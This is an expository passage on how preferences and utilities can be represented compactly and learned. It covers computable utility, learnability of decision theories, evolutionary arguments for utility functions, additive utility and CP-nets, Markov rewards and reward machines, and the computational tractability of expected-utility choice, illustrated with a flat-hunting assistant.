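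Lopez-Wild's version of the theorem deals with such cases by requiring preferences to be "computable continuous". First, strict preferences must survive small changes, so if the tenant prefers P to Q, they must also prefer any lottery close enough to P. Second, for any simple lottery, meaning one with finitely many outcomes and fractions for probabilities, there must be one program that lists everything the tenant strictly prefers to it and another that lists everything strictly worse. These lists are infinite, so the programs never finish, but each program eventually covers anything that belongs on its list.

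A program can therefore confirm a strict preference by waiting for it to appear on a list, but it can never confirm a tie, because a tied lottery appears on neither list. If the program tests whether B is exactly as good as a 75% chance of A, and the two are tied, it will wait forever.

The program can avoid the problem by running two tests at once. For example, it can check whether B is better than a one-third chance of A and whether B is worse than a two-thirds chance. At least one of these must be true, so at least one test will end, and either result cuts a third off the range. By repeating this, the program can find u(B) to any desired precision without having to recognise a tie.

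Lopez-Wild proves that if preferences are computable continuous and meet the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they have a computable utility function. The proof also shows how to compute one from the preferences. As in the original theorem, any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit.

Lopez-Wild has only a partial result in the other direction. A computable utility function produces computable continuous preferences if the set of outcomes is "computably compact", meaning that whenever an infinite list of open regions covers the whole set, a program can find finitely many of them that cover it. Rents from £0 to £5,000, including both ends, form such a set, but the full number line doesn't. The condition gives the program an upper and lower limit on the utilities, which the proof uses to compute averages. Whether the result holds without computable compactness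 is an open question.

"Computable" here means only that some program would eventually produce the answer. Lopez-Wild sets aside how much time and memory the program would need, and leaves the search for efficient methods to later work.

### How many choices does an observer need to see?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Often nobody knows them, for instance the chance that a landlord will decide to sell. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, study agents who have to form their own probabilities. The agent chooses between bets that pay a stated amount in each possible state of the world. Basu and Echenique assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount, so an observer knows the utilities and has to learn only the agent's beliefs.

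A theory of choice can be measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions an experimenter could choose such that the theory would fit any possible set of answers. One motivating example is a journal editor who suspects that no result of a theorist's experiment could have contradicted the theory. If the experiment asks more questions than the VC dimension, at least one possible set of answers would contradict the theory. The number of examples an observer needs to predict new choices also grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and halving the acceptable error rate roughly doubles that number.

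Assuming only completeness and transitivity gives an infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many options. This is because any set of answers fits some ranking if no option appears in more than one question. Kalai's earlier result, that a number of examples proportional to the number of options is enough, gives no finite bound in this case.

Expected utility does much better, and Basu and Echenique compare it with two alternatives. Economists developed both to describe people who avoid bets with unknown odds, a behavior that ordinary probabilities cannot explain. In Choquet expected utility, the agent gives a weight to every set of states, and the weights don't have to add up as probabilities do. With ten states, there are 1,022 adjustable weights instead of nine adjustable probabilities. In max–min expected utility, the agent considers many probability distributions and judges each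 bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility.

| Theory | What describes the agent's beliefs | Questions that can test it, 10 states | Questions that can test it, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One probability per state | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet expected utility | One weight per set of states | More than 250 | More than 180,000 |
| Max–min expected utility | A set of probability distributions | No number is enough | No number is enough |

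With three or more states, the max–min theory is so flexible that an observer could fit any amount of data and still predict badly. Basu and Echenique note that restricting the theory can fix this, for example by limiting the complexity of the set of distributions.

Independence is again the most important axiom. Basu and Echenique show that preferences that are complete, transitive and independent have a VC dimension of at most one more than the number of states, even without continuity. They also point out that some theories with a single adjustable number have an infinite VC dimension, so having few numbers doesn't by itself make a theory easy to learn. Expected utility is easy to learn because the unknown numbers enter it only through a weighted sum.

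Probabilities and utilities play the same role in that sum, so the same reasoning applies if the observer knows the probabilities and has to learn the utilities. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, and an observer who knows neither the probabilities nor the utilities will need more.

### Keeping values apart from beliefs

An assistant that stores utilities for flats can keep them separate from what it believes about the market. Suppose the second tenant faces the same choice as the first, between signing for B and waiting for A. The assistant should sign if the chance of getting A is 50%, because B is worth 0.75. If another applicant withdraws and the chance rises to 80%, it should wait, even though the tenant likes the flats exactly as much as before.

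If the assistant instead stored a list of which actions to prefer, it would have to rewrite the list each time the odds changed. Twenty actions form 190 pairs, and one piece of news about flat A could reverse the preference in many of them. Preparing for every possible set of odds would again require the 15.6 billion comparisons between lotteries. When utilities are stored separately from probabilities, the assistant updates one probability and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If the tenant changes jobs, the assistant updates the utilities and keeps its beliefs about landlords.

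Russell and Norvig (1995) give the example of an automated taxi in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook. If it starts to rain, a program that works out how to reach its goal only has to update its beliefs about the brakes, and its driving changes accordingly. A program that follows fixed rules, such as "in this situation, do that", would need many of them rewritten. The lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* similarly divide a decision into what the agent can do, what it believes and what it prefers. New observations update only the beliefs.

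The separation also makes mistakes easier to trace. Russell and Norvig describe a pedestrian who checks the road, starts to cross and is hit by a cargo door that fell off an airliner. They argue that crossing was still rational, because rationality depends on expected success given what the agent has perceived. Similarly, if the tenant ends up in D, a programmer can check whether the assistant had the wrong utilities, had the wrong probabilities or was just unlucky, which would be harder with only a list of preferred actions.

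The drawback of storing utilities is that the assistant has to do a calculation for every choice. In a small world that never changes, it can be better to store the actions instead. Another set of slides, *Rational Decisions*, gives the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe. The game has only a few thousand positions, and a program that stores the right move for each can be fully rational without storing any utilities or probabilities.

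The separation also depends on how the programmer describes the outcomes. If the tenant would mind D more after nearly getting A, then "D after a near miss" has to be a separate outcome with its own utility, and each such distinction adds another number.

### Why might evolution produce utility functions?

The economist Arthur Robson has similarly asked why natural selection would give animals a utility function when it could have given them a fixed response to each situation.

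Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares nature to an employer deciding how much to leave to an employee who knows more about local conditions. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with an animal choosing which foods to look for and where. The effect of diet on the number of offspring stays much the same over many generations, so natural selection can build it in. Where each food is easiest to find changes too quickly for that, but the animal can learn it. The best design is therefore to build in the value of different diets as a utility function and leave the choice of food and place to the animal. Robson (2002), in *Evolution and Human Nature*, likewise separates inherited preferences from beliefs shaped by local knowledge.

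Robson's formal model is a "two-armed bandit", a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. We can think of them as two feeding grounds that an animal visits many times. Each visit yields some amount of food, and each amount leads to an expected rate of offspring. The animal alternates between the grounds and keeps a running total of how far one leads the other in utility. When the lead passes a fixed threshold, it stays with the leading ground for good.

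*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows that this rule is evolutionarily optimal if the utilities match the expected rates of offspring. The animal needs no beliefs about probabilities, because the running total takes their place. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that performs this well for every possible pair of feeding grounds must produce the same choices as that utility function.

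Rayo and Robson (2012) argue in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that a utility for food helps an animal, even though food matters to evolution only as a means to offspring. Evolutionary history has already established that food is valuable, and the utility passes this on. An individual has too few offspring to learn it by counting them. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓, and option B has these chances reversed. An animal that tries each option once, picks the one that did better and breaks ties at random will pick A only two thirds of the time. It then averages about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal with a built-in preference for A. After ten generations of this choice, the animal with the built-in preference would have almost twice as many descendants.

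Robson also compares the resources needed to store preferences, much like the comparison between a pairwise table and a utility function, but adds a fixed amount for utilities. If encoding the better of two options takes d units of resources, doing so for every pair of N options takes d × N(N − 1)/2. Encoding utilities takes C + cN, where c is the amount per option and C is the fixed amount needed to be able to compare them. If c equals d and C is 10,000 times as much, utilities take fewer resources for 143 or more options.

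The utilities may also be coarse, because nerve signals have limited precision. In another of Robson's models, an animal can tell only whether an option is above or below some threshold, and it picks at random when both options are on the same side. The best threshold is the median of the options it meets, and even then it chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. Three thresholds, or two bits per option, reduce this to one in eight, and 1,023 thresholds, or ten bits, reduce it to about one in 2,000. The best thresholds are closest together where options are most common. This spacing preserves the order of the options but distorts the distances between them, so averaging the levels would be a poor way to evaluate gambles.

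Evolution doesn't always favour averaging either. Robson discusses an example by William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which winters are equally likely to be snowy or clear. In the extreme case, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark animals survive only clear ones. Each animal has a 50% chance of surviving whatever its colour. But an all-white lineage dies out in the first clear winter, while a large lineage with randomly coloured members loses only about half of them each winter. The average decides which lineage wins when each animal's risks are independent, but not when all the animals face the same risk.

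### Vromen's objections

The philosopher Jack Vromen criticises most steps of this argument in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He calls it arbitrary to assume that an animal with fixed responses would need a separate one for every pair of options. This objection seems right, since a built-in ranked list would also avoid encoding every pair. Vromen adds that comparing utilities takes effort every time, which Robson's fixed cost C leaves out. He thinks it is far from obvious that utilities take fewer resources than fixed responses once we count genetic encoding, growing a brain and running it.

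Vromen objects to the feeding-ground model because keeping an accurate running total over a long trial takes a good memory, especially for an animal with other things to attend to. He suggests a less demanding rule, which is to stay after a satisfying visit and switch after a disappointing one. The rule requires no memory of earlier visits, but it isn't optimal because the animal may keep switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has taken utilities for granted and explained why being clever enough to use them is an advantage. The converse result doesn't settle the matter, because an animal whose behaviour is entirely fixed can also choose as if it had a utility function.

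Vromen prefers an alternative drawn from evolutionary psychology and from work on simple rules of thumb by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues. On this view, people have many specialised mechanisms, each evolved for a recurring problem such as finding food or choosing a mate. For these recurring problems, such mechanisms are quicker than a general method and make fewer mistakes.

Vromen accepts that a general method could be worth its cost if enough of what an animal meets is new. The disagreement is partly about how often our ancestors faced new situations, and Vromen complains that Robson offers no historical evidence on this. Robson's case for separating values from beliefs is stronger than the cost argument. An animal can't use a ranked list of foods to work out whether a small chance of the best food is worth more than a good chance of the second best. The case for separation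 applies more clearly to the flat-hunting assistant, which faces new listings and new odds every day, while the tenant's reasons for wanting to live near work may last for years.

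## How is the encoding kept small when outcomes have many features or many steps?

Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of flat, and a table with one utility for each kind fits on any computer. But every extra feature doubles the table, so twenty features need about a million utilities and forty need about a trillion. Many ordinary choices have this many options. Endriss (2011) points out in the lecture slides *Preference Representation* that ten items can be divided among five people in 9,765,625 ways.

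An encoding can be much smaller than the table only if it uses a pattern in the tenant's preferences, because a ranking with no pattern has no short encoding.

### One weight per feature

The simplest pattern is that each feature adds the same amount to a flat's utility, whatever else the flat has. The tenant then has an additive utility function, which is a sum with a separate term for each feature:

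u(flat) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if the flat has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. With ten features, the agent stores ten weights instead of 1,024 utilities, and with forty, it stores forty weights instead of about a trillion utilities.

The weights are also quick to learn. *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a standard form in which the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1 and the weights add up to 1. Each weight is then the difference in utility between two flats that differ only in that feature, so a program can find it without considering the other weights. To find the weight of a balcony, the assistant can ask the same questions about gambles as before, for a flat whose only good feature is a balcony. Ten answers per weight, or 100 in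 all, keep the total error for any flat below half a percentage point. Asking about every kind of flat separately took 7,154 answers and was less precise.

The saving depends on a strong assumption, which the textbook calls additive independence. If a balcony adds 2 points to a flat near work, it must also add 2 points to every other flat, however far from work.

This assumption can fail if, for example, the value of a garage depends on the rent. Suppose one of the ten features is whether the rent is low enough for the tenant to keep their car. If they keep it, they prefer a flat with a garage. If they have to sell it, they don't care about the garage. The garage's weight would have to be positive in the first case and zero in the second, so no set of weights even puts the flats in the right order.

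The textbook calls two features complements if having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, like a flight and a hotel room for the same trip, and substitutes if having both is worth less, like two outings on the same day. An additive function can't represent either relationship.

Adding up a separate weight for each feature can get some utilities wrong and still rank the outcomes correctly. Suppose flats differ only in having a balcony and a shared garden, and the tenant's utilities are 0 for neither, 3 for the balcony, 4 for the garden and 5 for both. The two features are substitutes, since having both is worth less than the sum of their separate values, 7. Weights of 3 and 4 still rank the four flats correctly, because the flat with both comes first whether its utility is 5 or 7. But the same weights would mislead the assistant about gambles. An even chance of both or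 neither is worth 2.5 to the tenant, less than the 3 for a certain balcony, but the assistant would calculate 3.5 from the weights and wrongly prefer the gamble.

### Small tables for features that interact

The assistant can account for the garage by using a joint table for the features that interact and single weights for the rest. This is called generalised additive utility, and it is a sum of small tables that each cover one group of features.

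Suppose the car, the garage and being near work affect each other. A car is more useful far from work, and a garage is more useful near work, where street parking is scarce. The tenant's utilities for the eight combinations are:

| | Far from work | Near work |
|---|---|---|
| No car, no garage | 0 | 6 |
| No car, garage | 0 | 6 |
| Car, no garage | 4 | 7 |
| Car and garage | 5 | 10 |

The other seven features have single weights: 5 for allowing pets, 4 for a spare room, 3 for a quiet street, 2 for a balcony, 2 for a lift, 1 for furniture and 1 for a washing machine. The whole function takes 7 + 8 = 15 numbers instead of 1,024.

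One flat near work allows pets and has a balcony but no garage, and its rent lets the tenant keep the car. Its utility is 7 + 5 + 2 = 14. Another flat near work has a garage, a balcony and a quiet street but doesn't allow pets. If its rent also lets the tenant keep the car, its utility is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, and the assistant should choose it. If the rent is too high for the tenant to keep the car, its utility drops to 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, and the assistant should choose the flat that allows pets. In each case, the assistant looks up eight numbers and adds them.

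The groups of features can also overlap. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a diner whose preferred wine and preferred condiment both depend on whether the main course is beef or fish. No additive function fits this diner's ranking, but the sum of two tables does, one covering the main course and wine and the other the main course and condiment. Each table has four entries, so together they are no smaller than a list of the eight possible meals, but with more features the tables become much smaller than the list. If there are twenty features with two values each, and each feature interacts only with the next, nineteen tables with 76 entries in total replace a list of more than a million.

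A programmer can also write a table as a list of weights for combinations of features, where each weight counts only if the flat has every feature in the combination. The table for the car, the garage and being near work then needs five numbers instead of eight: 6 for near work, 4 for the car, −3 for the car and near work together, 1 for the car and the garage together, and 2 for all three. Endriss shows that every utility function on yes-or-no features has exactly one such list, but the list can be extremely long even when another notation can describe the same preferences briefly. For example, if a flat with none of the ten features has utility 1 and every other flat has utility 0, the list needs all 1,024 combinations, while a programmer who can also use the word "not" needs only one rule.

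### Learning the tables from comparisons

These tables are harder to learn by asking about one number at a time, because the same feature can appear in several of them. But the assistant can learn them from comparisons between whole flats, even if it doesn't know in advance which features interact.

Bigot and colleagues treat every possible table entry as an unknown number. Each time the tenant prefers one flat to another, the entries for the first must add up to more than the entries for the second. This produces a list of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The programmer only has to limit the size of the groups, for example to three features.

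Forty yes-or-no features can describe about a trillion kinds of flat. With groups of at most three features, there are about 82,000 possible entries, and only 10,700 of them can vary independently. The number of comparisons the program needs for accurate predictions grows roughly in proportion to the number of independent entries. As with expected utility, learning is easy because the unknown numbers enter only through a sum.

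The guarantee assumes the tenant never makes a mistake and no group of features is larger than the limit. If either assumption is false, the inequalities may have no solution. Bigot and colleagues suggest allowing each inequality to be violated by some amount and minimising the total violation. They expect small groups to be enough in practice because people's preferences usually involve few features at a time.

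Domshlak and Joachims (2005), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, treat every combination of feature values, of any size, as a feature in its own right, so any ranking can be represented by an additive utility function. Ten yes-or-no features have 59,048 such combinations, far more than there are kinds of flat. Their program looks for the smallest weights that agree with all the tenant's comparisons. These turn out to be a weighted sum of the descriptions of the flats in those comparisons, so the program can store one coefficient for each comparison, along with the two flats compared, instead of writing out the weights. To score a new flat, it counts how many combinations that flat shares with each stored one, which is 2ᵐ − 1 if m features match.

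After fifty comparisons, the program stores fifty coefficients and a hundred short descriptions. This record is small because the tenant has answered few questions, and the tenant's preferences may still be complicated. Many utility functions would fit the same fifty answers, and the program picks one by favoring small weights.

### Storing conditional statements

Many people would find it easier to say "if there's no lift, I'd prefer a low floor" than to give numbers or answer questions about gambles. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to store such statements directly. For each feature, a CP-net (conditional preference network) lists which other features affect the preference about it and which value is better in each case.

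Each statement compares options that are otherwise the same. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood and price, not claiming that any round table would be better than any square one.

Here is a small net for flats that differ in having a lift, being on a high or low floor, and having a balcony:

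- **Lift:** a lift is better than no lift.
- **Floor:** with a lift, a high floor is better. Without one, a low floor is better.
- **Balcony:** on a high floor, a balcony is better. On a low floor, no balcony is better, because burglars could climb onto it.

Storing these five statements takes one bit each, plus a short record of which feature depends on which. A net with ten features in a chain like this has nineteen statements.

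To compare two flats, the assistant looks for a chain of changes that leads from one to the other, where each step changes a single feature and is an improvement according to the net. Suppose the first flat is on a high floor with no lift, the second is on a low floor with a lift, and neither has a balcony. Without a lift, a low floor is better, so the assistant can first change the floor and then add the lift. Both changes are improvements, so by transitivity the tenant prefers the second flat.

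The order of the changes matters. Suppose the assistant starts again from the flat with no lift, a high floor and no balcony, and wants to reach one with no lift, a low floor and a balcony. It has to add the balcony first and then lower the floor. If it lowers the floor first, it can't then add the balcony, because adding one on a low floor makes the flat worse.

The five statements settle 27 of the 28 comparisons between the eight kinds of flat. They don't settle whether a low flat with a lift and a balcony is better than a low flat with neither. The first goes against the tenant's preferences about the floor and the balcony, and the second goes against the preference for a lift. No chain of improvements connects the two flats in either direction, so the net leaves them incomparable.

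### How hard is it to compare two flats?

The assistant can try every chain when there are three features, but with forty it may have to search among a trillion kinds of flat. How much of this work it can avoid depends on the shape of the net. Boutilier and colleagues proved this for nets of yes-or-no features that are acyclic, meaning that no feature depends on itself through others.

| Shape of the net | Time to compare two flats |
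|---|---|
| Each feature depends on at most one other | Grows with the square of the number of features |
| No loops, even if the direction of dependence is ignored, and few influences on each feature | Polynomial |
| At most one path of influence from any feature to any other | NP-complete in general |
| Any shape, including circular dependence | PSPACE-complete |

The flat net above belongs in the first row. For nets like this, the program can work upwards from the features that nothing else depends on and never has to undo a change.

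The result in the last row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, which includes all of NP.

Goldsmith and colleagues proved this by turning planning problems into CP-nets. A planning problem asks whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting situation to a goal. They break each action into smaller ones that change only one thing, and turn each smaller action into a preference statement. For example, "if the door is open, the robot can pick up the box" becomes "if the door is open, holding the box is better than not holding it". A chain of improvements then leads from the start to the goal exactly when a plan exists. So a fast method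 for comparing outcomes in any CP-net would also solve these planning problems.

A program can search with little memory because it only has to keep track of the current flat and the next change. But according to Boutilier and colleagues, even some acyclic nets need chains of changes whose length grows exponentially with the number of features.

A sum of small tables avoids this search, because the assistant only has to add up one entry from each table for each flat and compare the two totals. However, finding the best possible flat can be easier with an acyclic CP-net. The assistant sets each feature in turn to its best value given those already set, starting with features that don't depend on any others, so it would pick a lift, then a high floor, then a balcony. If the building has no lift, the same method gives a low floor and no balcony. With a sum of tables, finding the best combination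 can be NP-hard even if each table covers only two features.

An assistant with a CP-net can also avoid the hardest comparisons if it only has to show the tenant a list. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the net is acyclic, the assistant can order any set of flats consistently with it, using quick tests that never search for a chain. If the net leaves two flats incomparable, either may come first.

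### What can a CP-net express that a sum can't?

A sum gives every flat a number, so any two flats are either ranked or tied. A CP-net can leave two flats incomparable. This is useful if the tenant has made only a few statements, because the assistant can tell which comparisons follow from those statements and which would be guesses. It is also useful if the tenant can't compare the two flats.

In exchange, acyclic CP-nets can't represent many rankings that a sum can. Under the all-else-equal reading, a feature that influences others automatically takes priority over them. In the net for the flat, violating the lift preference is worse than violating the floor preference, although the tenant never said so. The net also can't record that a balcony and a quiet street together make up for having no lift, whereas a sum can do so with three weights. Goldsmith and colleagues note that with yes-or-no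 features, the share of complete rankings that fit some acyclic net becomes exponentially small as features are added.

Some simple preferences don't fit an acyclic net either. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. The preference for each feature depends on the other, so the net must contain a cycle. A sum can represent the same statements with one table of four entries, but the programmer has to decide whether meat with red wine is better than fish with white wine, which the diner never said.

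Indifference can also make stated preferences contradictory. Suppose a tenant says they don't care about having a lift, but they prefer a high floor if there is one and a low floor if there isn't. A high floor with a lift is then better than a low floor with a lift, which is as good as a low floor without one, which is better than a high floor without one. But because the tenant doesn't care about the lift, a high floor without one is as good as a high floor with one, so the first flat is better than itself. The tenant probably meant only that the floor should suit the lift. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two features as one, which gives something much like a joint table.

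### Rewards for steps instead of histories

An agent that acts over time has the same storage problem, because its outcomes are whole histories. Suppose each day the assistant can search for new listings, arrange a viewing, make an offer or wait. Over twenty days, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 1.1 trillion. If each sequence leads to a different history, a table with one utility per history needs about 1.1 trillion numbers, and more if chance affects what happens.

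In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act through trial and error, programmers usually avoid this with a reward function, which gives each step a number based only on the current state and the action the agent takes. A state describes the situation, such as which offers are open and how many viewings the assistant has booked. If the assistant distinguishes 100 states and can take four actions in each, it needs 400 rewards, whether the search lasts twenty days or two hundred.

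The utility of a history is then the sum of its rewards, usually with less weight on later ones:

u(history) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is additive utility again, with steps in place of features.

The sum also lets the assistant plan one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Suppose the tenant is staying in a hotel, and each night there lowers their utility by 0.05. Flat B, worth 0.75, is available until the last day. Each day, flat A, worth 1, has an even chance of becoming available by the next day. For simplicity, γ is 1.

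- **Last day:** the assistant signs for B, which is worth 0.75.
- **One day before:** waiting is worth −0.05 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.825, so it should wait.
- **Two days before:** waiting is worth −0.05 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.825 = 0.8625, so it should wait.

Each line uses only the result of the line before, so the assistant never has to list the possible histories. For twenty days, 100 states and four actions, it makes 20 × 100 × 4 = 8,000 calculations like these. This method, called dynamic programming, works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the assistant got there. The method also requires the tenth night in the hotel to be no worse than the first, unless the state records how long the tenant has stayed.

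Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) studies how to recover a reward function by watching an agent that already behaves optimally. It compares the reward function with a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

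The reward function is larger than the policy, though, when both are written out as tables. A policy for 100 states and four actions takes two bits per state, or 200 bits, while a reward for each of the 400 state-action pairs takes 4,000 bits at ten bits each. The claim about succinctness holds only if the rewards follow a short rule. The flat-hunting assistant's rewards do, because they can all be calculated from the fifteen numbers for flats and the one for a night in the hotel. The best policy may not follow such a short rule, because it also depends on the odds of each flat becoming available.

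The case for transfer is stronger, since rewards, like utilities, stay the same when the odds change. Rewards are also easier to combine. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and one of two smaller pieces, which lie on either side of the route. It knows the best route for getting the big piece and each small one. If it wants all three, averaging the two routes would take it straight to the big piece and past both small ones. It has to combine the goals and then plan a new route.

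An observer can't identify an agent's reward function just by watching the agent. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For instance, a reward of zero for every step makes every policy optimal.

### Tasks that no such reward function expresses

A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

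One of the paper's examples has two states with two actions in each, like a commute in which a tenant can walk or take the bus each morning and evening. If the tenant wants to walk at least one way each day, three of the four possible policies are acceptable: walking both ways, walking only in the morning, and walking only in the evening.

If the three acceptable policies must all score the same, then switching from walking to the bus can't change the score, either in the morning or in the evening. Taking the bus both ways therefore scores the same too, and the reward fails to rule it out. If the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable one, a designer can give 1 for each walk and 0 for each bus ride. The acceptable policies then score 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one scores 0. But an agent that maximises reward will always walk both ways, although the tenant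 was also happy with walking one way and taking the bus the other.

A cycling tenant's commute fails even the looser standard. The tenant can cycle both ways or take the bus both ways, but a mixture would leave the bicycle at the wrong end. If m is the morning reward and e is the evening reward, the acceptable policies total m(cycle) + e(cycle) and m(bus) + e(bus), while the unacceptable ones total m(cycle) + e(bus) and m(bus) + e(cycle). Both pairs add up to the same amount, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the evening rewards.

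Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time methods that, for a given task and environment, either find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists, so a designer can check before training an agent.

Abel and Ho report a 2023 proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if the preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth condition means that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by γ, which can shrink the difference but never reverse it. The cyclist prefers to cycle home after cycling in, but to take the bus home after taking the bus in, so the cyclist's preferences fail this condition. They still fail it even though Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from step to step.

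Abel and colleagues' methods check one task at a time and don't give general conditions that a task has to meet. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that call for caution about risk, and those that depend on what the agent could do, such as always being able to withdraw an offer.

One solution is to put the missing information into the state. If the cyclist's evening state includes how they travelled in the morning, a reward of 1 for going home the same way is enough. Reward machines generalize this. A reward machine is a small automaton that moves between memory states as events occur, and the reward depends on the current memory state and what the agent does. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) describes these machines as a compact representation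 of rewards that can depend on the entire history.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that has to collect ore and then take it to a marketplace. The agent earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, and nothing if it does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap. The reward machine only has to store which stage the agent has reached and which metal it has. Once this memory is part of the state, the reward is Markov, so ordinary learning methods work again. The paper also extends reward machines to noisy rewards, which the original version couldn't represent. Abel and Ho also mention work from 2025 that lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping its total within a range, by adding a record of the total so far.

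The memory adds little storage if the task depends on only a few facts about the past. With two memory states, the assistant's 400 rewards become 800, and with ten they become 4,000. If every detail of a twenty-day history mattered, the machine could need a separate memory state for each of the 1.1 trillion histories, and the reward function would be no smaller than the table it replaced.

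## Does a compact utility function make decisions easy to compute?

A small utility function saves storage, but the assistant also has to evaluate and maximise it. Evaluating the function means working out the number for a given outcome, and maximising it means finding the option with the highest expected utility. Both are quick when a tenant is choosing one flat. The assistant looks up eight numbers and adds them, and it does this thirty times if there are thirty flats on the market.

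Maximising utility becomes harder when the assistant must make many choices at once, because every combination of choices is a separate option. It is also harder to evaluate outcomes that are more complicated than a form with ten yes-or-no answers.

### A short formula that is hard to maximise

Suppose the assistant registers the tenant with several letting agencies. Each agency has an east list and a west list, and an applicant can join only one of them. Which lists lead to an offer depends on which new building opens first. Let xᵢ be 1 if agency i makes an offer and 0 if it doesn't. The tenant needs only one flat, so a second offer is worth nothing:

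u = f(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ), where f(0) = 0 and f is 1 for any total of 1 or more.

This function fits on one line, and evaluating it only takes counting the offers. Here is a case with three agencies and four buildings, each equally likely to open first:

| Building that opens first | Lists that lead to an offer |
|---|---|
| Ash House | Agency 1 east, agency 2 east |
| Birch House | Agency 1 west, agency 3 east |
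| Cedar House | Agency 2 west, agency 3 west |
| Elm House | Agency 1 east, agency 3 west |

If the assistant considers each agency separately, it joins the east list at agency 1 and the west list at agency 3, because each of these lists can lead to an offer in two buildings and the other list at that agency in only one. The two lists at agency 2 are equally good. Whichever one the assistant joins there, the tenant gets no offer if Birch House opens first, so the chance of an offer is 75%. But joining east at agency 1, west at agency 2 and east at agency 3 guarantees an offer.

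With three agencies, the assistant can check all eight combinations. With forty, there are about a trillion, although the table describing the problem still has only one short row per building. The assistant's task is a well-known problem called MAX 2-SAT. The input is a list of statements of the form "this or that", such as "agency 1 is east or agency 2 is east", and the task is to make as many of them true as possible. Michael Garey and colleagues proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-hard. (If some combination makes every statement true, a program can find it quickly. The hard cases are those where none does.)

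The decision is hard because f is curved and the assistant doesn't know which building will open first. If every extra offer were worth as much as the first, f would be a straight line, and the assistant could pick the better list at each agency without considering the other agencies. If it knew which building would open first, it could join the lists for that building.

### Which utility functions are tractable?

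In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara generalised this kind of example to an agent that makes n decisions at once, each from its own short menu of lotteries. The lotteries can be correlated, as the waiting lists are. If each menu has k lotteries, the description of the problem grows in proportion to n × k, but there are kⁿ combinations.

Camara considers three conditions on the agent's choices:

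- **Rational:** the choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- **Tractable:** a program could make all of these choices in time polynomial in the length of the description.
- **Symmetric:** swapping the outcomes of two decisions makes no difference, just as £100 from one share is as good as £100 from another.

Camara's first theorem is that if P ≠ NP, an agent that meets all three conditions must have an additive utility function. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but can't find one in polynomial time. Conversely, an additive function is tractable to maximise in this setting if its terms are quick to compute, because the agent can make each decision separately. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experimenters have found that people often do it.

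The theorem strongly restricts investors who care only about total income. Their utility is f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is additive only if f is a straight line. An investor who dislikes risk has a curved f, so they can't always maximise expected utility in polynomial time.

The proof has to work for every curve, and the waiting-list argument doesn't always carry over directly. If utility is the square of the total, two offers are worth 4 and one is worth 1, so the assistant might try to get two offers for the same building and neglect another building. Camara solves this by splitting each scenario into three equally likely parts and changing the payoffs. Call a list "right" if it fits the scenario:

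- **Part 1:** each right list pays √(2/3), or about 0.82, and each wrong list pays nothing.
- **Part 2:** one agency's list pays 1 if it is wrong, and the other's pays 1 if it is right.
- **Part 3:** the two agencies swap roles.

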